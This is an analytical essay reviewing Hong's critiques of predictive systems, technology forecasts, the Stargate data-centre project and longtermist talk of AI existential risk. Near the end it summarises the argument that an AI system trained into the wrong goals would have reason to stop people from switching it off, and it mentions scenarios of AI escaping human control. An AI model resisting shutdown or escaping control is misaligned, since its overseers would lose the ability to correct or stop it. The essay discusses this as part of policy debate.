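Liu and colleagues, four of whom wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, agree with Hong that a predictive system changes policy. They conclude that institutions should design and evaluate such a system like any other policy, by comparing what happens to people with and without it.

Wisconsin gave schools a score for each pupil's risk of dropping out but no guidance on how to respond, and an observational study found little or no effect. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University tested a data-driven programme that included advising, and graduation rates rose by seven percentage points. In an American programme for unemployed workers, those with a moderate predicted risk of using up their benefits gained most from the services, so the people at highest risk are not always the ones to help first.

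Institutions sometimes don't need individual predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest lotteries among eligible people, which are easier to understand and do not concentrate benefits or harms on one group. Institutions can also help whole schools or neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model of aid in which targeting individuals works better than targeting such units only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

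This approach addresses many of Hong's worries if somebody measures the right things. A trial of the shop's software that recorded only sales and wages would miss the nursery bills. Liu and colleagues concede that evaluations tend to undervalue dignity and autonomy because these are hard to count. *Performative Prediction* (2023) offers a partial remedy. A prediction is "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a bank expects a borrower to default and charges an interest rate that makes default more likely. The strength of this effect can be used to measure the predictor's power. This measure would capture the parents who rearranged their weeks around the software, but could miss a colleague who simply put up with the uncertainty.

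Hong's claim about unequal predictability is the strongest. A researcher can test it by recording how much notice people get, whether they can appeal and who suffers when a forecast is wrong. His claim that prediction is only secondarily about knowledge is much weaker outside policing and management. Doctors use a sepsis alarm to learn which patients are about to become dangerously ill, and an alarm that cannot identify these patients is useless.

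### Why disclosure is not enough

In *Why Transparency Won't Save Us*, an essay for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, Hong argues that publishing the details of a system will not fix a problem that lies in who makes the decisions. He objects to the assumption that information will shame the powerful into behaving better, since the powerful often control the information. When researchers at New York University recruited volunteers to build a public database of political advertising on Facebook, the company threatened to sue. Facebook's Oversight Board can rule on individual posts, but it has no binding authority over the company's algorithms or business strategy.

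His most striking example is from Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August 2020. Users reported a group called the Kenosha Guard to Facebook more than 400 times for inciting violence. The company had this information but did nothing with it until after a gunman had killed two protesters in the city. Facebook later said it had found no evidence that the gunman followed the group, so removing it earlier might not have prevented the deaths.

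Tech Policy Press' *Democracy in the Dark* defends transparency on the grounds that citizens have to see what they are governing. Hong does not deny this, but he borrows the journalism scholar Michael Schudson's view of transparency as a "secondary or procedural morality", which works only in combination with other things. An Idaho case that Liu and colleagues describe fits this view. The state cut disabled residents' Medicaid assistance by 20–30% without explanation and fought to keep the assessment's scoring instructions secret. The residents needed those instructions to challenge errors, but they also needed a class action and years of legal work to make use of disclosure. A judge ordered the state to disclose and test the assessment, and litigation continued to make it comply.

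Hong instead wants legal, political and economic pressure strong enough to make companies both release information and act on it. He also wants to change how economic and political power is distributed. He is sceptical of relying on individual consent. In another essay, *Control Creep*, he argues that people cannot sensibly trade their data for convenience when the company keeps finding new uses for it. One of his examples is a Pennsylvania woman who reported a sexual assault and was then charged with false reporting, partly because her Fitbit data seemed to contradict her.

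He does not specify which laws would create the pressure. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove want legislatures to require that predictive inferences be scientifically testable, to set an expiry date on them, and to let people escape the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify. An expiry date would protect people on a list like Chicago's even if they never learned they were on it.

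## Recycled technological futures, AI and existential risk

When a public forecast about technology fails, its promoters can move the date and make it again. Hong calls a publicly promoted vision like this a technofuture. In *Technofutures in Stasis* (2021), he traces one from the 1990s to today's "smart" appliances and argues that its assumptions about work and home have stayed the same even as the gadgets have changed.

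### Ubiquitous computing and the waiting room

The vision was ubiquitous computing, or "ubicomp", in which computers would become so widespread that people stopped noticing them. Its main promoter was Mark Weiser, chief technologist at Xerox PARC, a Californian laboratory famous for its work on the graphical user interface. Hong worked through Weiser's papers at Stanford. They include a 1990 funding application to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which Weiser gave the project's outcome as "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." He won the grant. After it expired, he applied for another in 1994 and ended that application with the same promise for December 31, 1997.

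By then Weiser had little to sell. The Liveboard, a large electronic whiteboard that colleagues could also write on from their own tablets, was on the market by the autumn of 1993. It was the only explicitly ubicomp device from PARC to reach the market before Weiser died in 1999. Two smaller devices remained prototypes. In 1996 Weiser left to found Tacit, a company that planned to make a gadget for syncing information across several machines. It closed a year later, and he went back to PARC.

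The idea of ubicomp was much more successful than the devices. In 1991 the editor of *Scientific American* asked Weiser for an article that would set an agenda. Over several months Weiser cut most of the data rates and network cell sizes that filled early drafts, and kept a story about Sal, an office worker with smart pens and a talking alarm clock. Within days of publication Bill Gates was recommending the article to Microsoft's executives, and it had over 17,000 citations when Hong wrote about it. Yet after a workshop in 1993, one PARC researcher admitted they still didn't know what ubicomp was. Another saw no harm in letting it "be all things to all people". Hong thinks this vagueness was useful because it let engineers, managers and funders work together without agreeing on what they were building.

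Hong compares the public to people in a waiting room, crowded around a keyhole to see the wonderful future on the other side of the door. While they wait, they put up with present problems that the future will supposedly solve. They don't have to believe in it completely. Hong borrows from the anthropology of ritual the idea that a church can survive its members' doubts as long as they keep attending. Similarly, people can distrust a smart device and still end up living with it because they had no say in its adoption.

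Two missed deadlines are weak evidence that a future will never come. Researchers have to promise funders results by the end of a grant, and many are too optimistic. Hong acknowledges that research on small computers, wireless networks and sensors eventually produced many inventions. In 2010, about 12 years after Weiser's second deadline, Apple released the iPad, which did much of what PARC's engineers had wanted from their tablet. The archive therefore shows that the predictions were badly timed, but Hong needs other evidence for his claim about what stayed the same.

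### The same office and the same kitchen

Hong draws partly on "The Office of the 21st Century", a 1992 article in the *Palo Alto Weekly*. It follows an imaginary worker called Kris, whose lift greets her by name and shows her a message from her boss asking for a project analysis. Everything happens faster, but Kris still has the boss, the meetings and the email. Hong partly blames this on PARC's habit of testing inventions on its own staff. Engineers who design for their own annoyances tend to produce improvements for people with jobs like theirs. One PARC experiment was a coffee pot that alerted people in their offices when the coffee was ready.

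They may also overlook what worries other people. A colleague wrote on a draft of Weiser's article that he needed "at least" to acknowledge privacy, but the published version barely did. Weiser was more thoughtful than this suggests. In a 1993 talk, he drew on feminist theory and rejected the idea of "computers magically meeting our desires". Hong complains that the publicity left such questions out. As early as 1991, one newspaper illustrated ubicomp with a couch potato receiving soda by pneumatic tube.

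Hong discusses household technology in *Same Old*, an essay for a wider audience in Real Life. In *The Jetsons*, a 1962 American cartoon about a family in 2062, a robot maid does most of the housework, but Jane Jetson is still a housewife who serves her husband refreshments after work. Hong compares this with the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's research on early twentieth-century appliances. Cowan found that washing machines and refrigerators did not necessarily reduce women's hours of housework. The machines often replaced paid servants, so an affluent housewife who had done no laundry now did some. Standards for childcare also rose.

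Hong's own examples suggest that assumptions about gender did change. In *The Jetsons* the worker and his boss are both men, while in the 1992 article Kris and her boss, Dianne, are both women. American time diaries also show women's housework falling from about 30 hours a week in 1965 to about 17 in 1995, while men's roughly doubled to 10. Women's paid jobs and smaller families probably explain more of this than appliances do. That fits Hong's view that gadgets alone do little to change social relations, but it also means that advertising can keep showing the same kind of home while real homes change. His evidence is stronger for the office, where Kris answers to Dianne much as George Jetson answers to his boss.

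### Prediction as a cosmogram

In his 2022 article *Predictions Without Futures*, Hong extends the argument to AI. He uses the word "cosmogram" for a universal model of how facts and values fit together. The term comes from religious studies, and Hong takes it from the historian of science John Tresch. People who share a cosmogram can disagree about the details. One enthusiast may expect intelligent robots by 2030 and another by 2050, but both picture technology carrying people beyond their human limits.

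Hong thinks prediction now plays this part for AI. If crime or unemployment is above all something to forecast, the natural response is to collect data and control the outcome. Full control never comes, so its promoters keep deferring it. *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022), a blog post that quotes the article at length, includes his account of why failure does them little harm. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that truly intelligent machines would arrive in the 1970s. Elon Musk later said that brain implants from his company Neuralink could make speech unnecessary within five to ten years. Hong reads Musk's forecast as a traditional performance that borrows plausibility from the future to justify spending and action now. He and Szpunar had found the same "epistemic black market" in police stings.

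Demonstrations help sustain belief. The University of Michigan's notice for his 2024 talk lists several, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, and a mechanical duck built in the eighteenth century by the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. The duck appeared to eat grain, digest it and excrete the remains, but Vaucanson had loaded the droppings beforehand.

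But some demonstrations are also tests, because the audience or an opponent can make the machine fail. When IBM's computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, the match was a spectacle that helped to sell IBM, but Kasparov chose his own moves, and he lost. Calling both kinds of demonstration rituals hides this difference, which investors and voters need to know about.

### Is Stargate a ruin?

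Hong gave a talk at Stanford in May 2025 called "Ruins of the Technofuture". According to the abstract in Stanford Humanities Center's *AI & Media Roundtable* (2025), these ruins include abandoned data centres and electronic waste, as well as unfinished projects such as prototypes and Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned high-tech city. One of his examples is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. President Trump presented it in January 2025, and four months later Hong described it as "quietly shriveled".

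He had some grounds for this. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts while Oracle and OpenAI were already building without SoftBank. In February 2026, The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* relayed a report that disagreements among the partners had stalled the project for more than a year.

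Construction went ahead nonetheless. Builders had started clearing land at the main site, in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024, almost eight months before Trump's announcement. Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) that all eight buildings were operating by November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts of power for computing and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle had confirmed delivery of six in September, and Epoch AI inferred the other two from the pace of construction.

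Abilene is only a small part of the plan. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites with over nine gigawatts planned, about as much as New York City uses at its peak. One of them, in Ohio, was little more than cleared land. Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter that another, in Shackelford County, Texas, received a permit in November for 620 gas engines. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* reports that OpenAI has also signed a 20-year lease on a ten-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio.

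Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes outages at Abilene that lasted for days during its first winter, and an expansion that OpenAI cancelled and Microsoft took over. The remaining sites could still shrink. Even so, by late 2026 Stargate was a poor example of infrastructure that companies announce and then let wither, which is how Hong had used it. He could drop the example without weakening his argument much, because a working data centre shows that investors believed a promise but doesn't show that the promise was true.

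### Longtermism and AI doom in "Clock"

Hong writes most directly about existential risk in *Clock* (2026), his chapter in *Predictions*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The chapter is speculative fiction set around 2036, and its narrator has met an entrepreneur who claims to have seen the 10,000 Year Clock. AI progress has levelled off and Jeff Bezos has lost interest in the clock. These events are fictional, but the narrator's opinions are easier to attribute to Hong because he supports them with references to real works.

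The target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live then. The narrator calls this reasoning "paper-thin". He remembers it as a brief alliance between Oxford philosophers and billionaires who wanted a justification for remaking civilisation and moved on once they found a better one. He also says longtermism carried older theories of eugenics and race science. That would be a serious charge against particular people, but it would not show that future lives don't matter.

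He objects mainly to "chrono-washing", a term from the scholar Michelle Bastian. People who take a very long view can treat climate disasters or the harms of AI as temporary fluctuations that wise management will eventually smooth out. This repeats the idea of the waiting room but extends the wait to ten thousand years.

The narrator then hears that a different part of the tech elite is funding another new clock, which will count down to an AI apocalypse. He is confused, because the people behind the first clock also pay for the biggest AI projects. He decides that utopia and dystopia are "identical twins", since both assume that technology follows an inevitable course and that somebody must predict and manage it.

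In their *Introduction* to the book, Hogan, Laser and Ongweso mention a related idea, "criti-hype", which means criticism that feeds the hype it attacks. A warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that the product is very powerful. The 2022 blog post had already applied Hong's article to AI doom in this way. Its writer added that people can easily agree that they don't want to go extinct, even if they could never agree on what AI should do for society.

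### Fearing AI without longtermism

*“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the important question is whether there is a high chance that everyone will die soon, and that claims about the far future distract from it. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in the next 30 years would mean 80 million expected deaths, nearly all of them among people already born. Someone who gave future generations no weight could still make preventing this her first priority. Accusing her of chrono-washing would be odd, since the disaster she fears would happen in her own lifetime.

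The history of existential risk studies supports Hong's criticism, though. *Democratising Risk* describes the field's founding approach as a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. On that approach, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches its technological potential, even if it survives. A permanent ban on advanced AI might therefore count as an existential catastrophe, but someone who only wanted the living to survive might welcome it. Hong's criticism is much stronger against the founding approach than against such a person.

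Many people who worry about existential risk from AI don't work for AI companies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that the two countries should assess the risks jointly. Senator Bernie Sanders, a career-long critic of billionaires, has brought American and Chinese computer scientists together to warn about AI.

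Others are less independent, because wealthy investors in AI companies have paid for a good deal of research on AI safety. Hong is right to ask what they get for their money, but knowing who paid for an argument only gives readers a reason to check it carefully. The usual argument is that developers cannot reliably control what goals a system acquires in training, and that a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Hong addresses neither step in "Clock", though he could have found plenty to dispute. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on such scenarios and describe the idea of AI escaping human control as "highly contested".

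The optimists and pessimists Hong calls "identical twins" may also disagree about whether companies should build AI faster or stop, even if they agree that it will be enormously powerful. Hong's phrase fits best where the same person holds both positions. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they continued to build it. It is reasonable to suspect that people who give such warnings are also claiming that only they are fit to build AI.

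In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They had people read different accounts of AI's dangers. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against chrono-washing among ordinary readers, but it doesn't show whether legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, respond the same way.

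### What has arrived

In his work on technofutures, Hong argues that promised capabilities keep receding into the future, and that social relations don't improve when those capabilities do arrive. The first claim has held up badly. His 2021 article describes software from the 1990s that could book a flight by voice if the caller spoke in clipped, specially structured sentences. People now talk to software in ordinary sentences. His 2022 article lists cars that "can really drive themselves" among the things that are always in the near future. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to other cities. By December 2026, AI systems had also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and could do days of a skilled programmer's work with little help.

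Minsky was wrong about the 1970s, but a forecast can be decades early and still be right about the direction. Hong's list also includes facial recognition that can determine a person's sexuality, which is a different sort of promise. Engineers could solve driving with better sensors and software, but neither will help determine sexuality from faces if faces don't contain that information. An account of broken promises needs to separate these cases, because some of the promises will eventually be kept and others won't.

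Hong could answer that he never denied the inventions, since he said in 2021 that many had arrived and in 2022 that the function of such predictions is not to foretell events. But he also describes a future that is "eternally deferred", and a reader who therefore expected little from AI would have been badly prepared for 2026. According to Hogan and colleagues, some contributors to *Predictions* felt during the slow publication process that events had already challenged parts of what they wrote.

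Hong's claim about social relations still holds, because the existence of a theorem or a driverless taxi doesn't show who benefits from it. Hong supports the claim mostly with illustrative cases, such as the Kiwibot, a delivery robot that turned out to be operated by student workers in Colombia. Such cases become less typical as machines do the work themselves, and the question is then what happens to the time they save.

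A well-known precedent is the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would work about 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown roughly as much as he expected, but a full-time job still takes up most of the week. George Jetson, who works two or three hours a week, lives in the future Keynes predicted, but he still has to commute to the office and answer to his boss.
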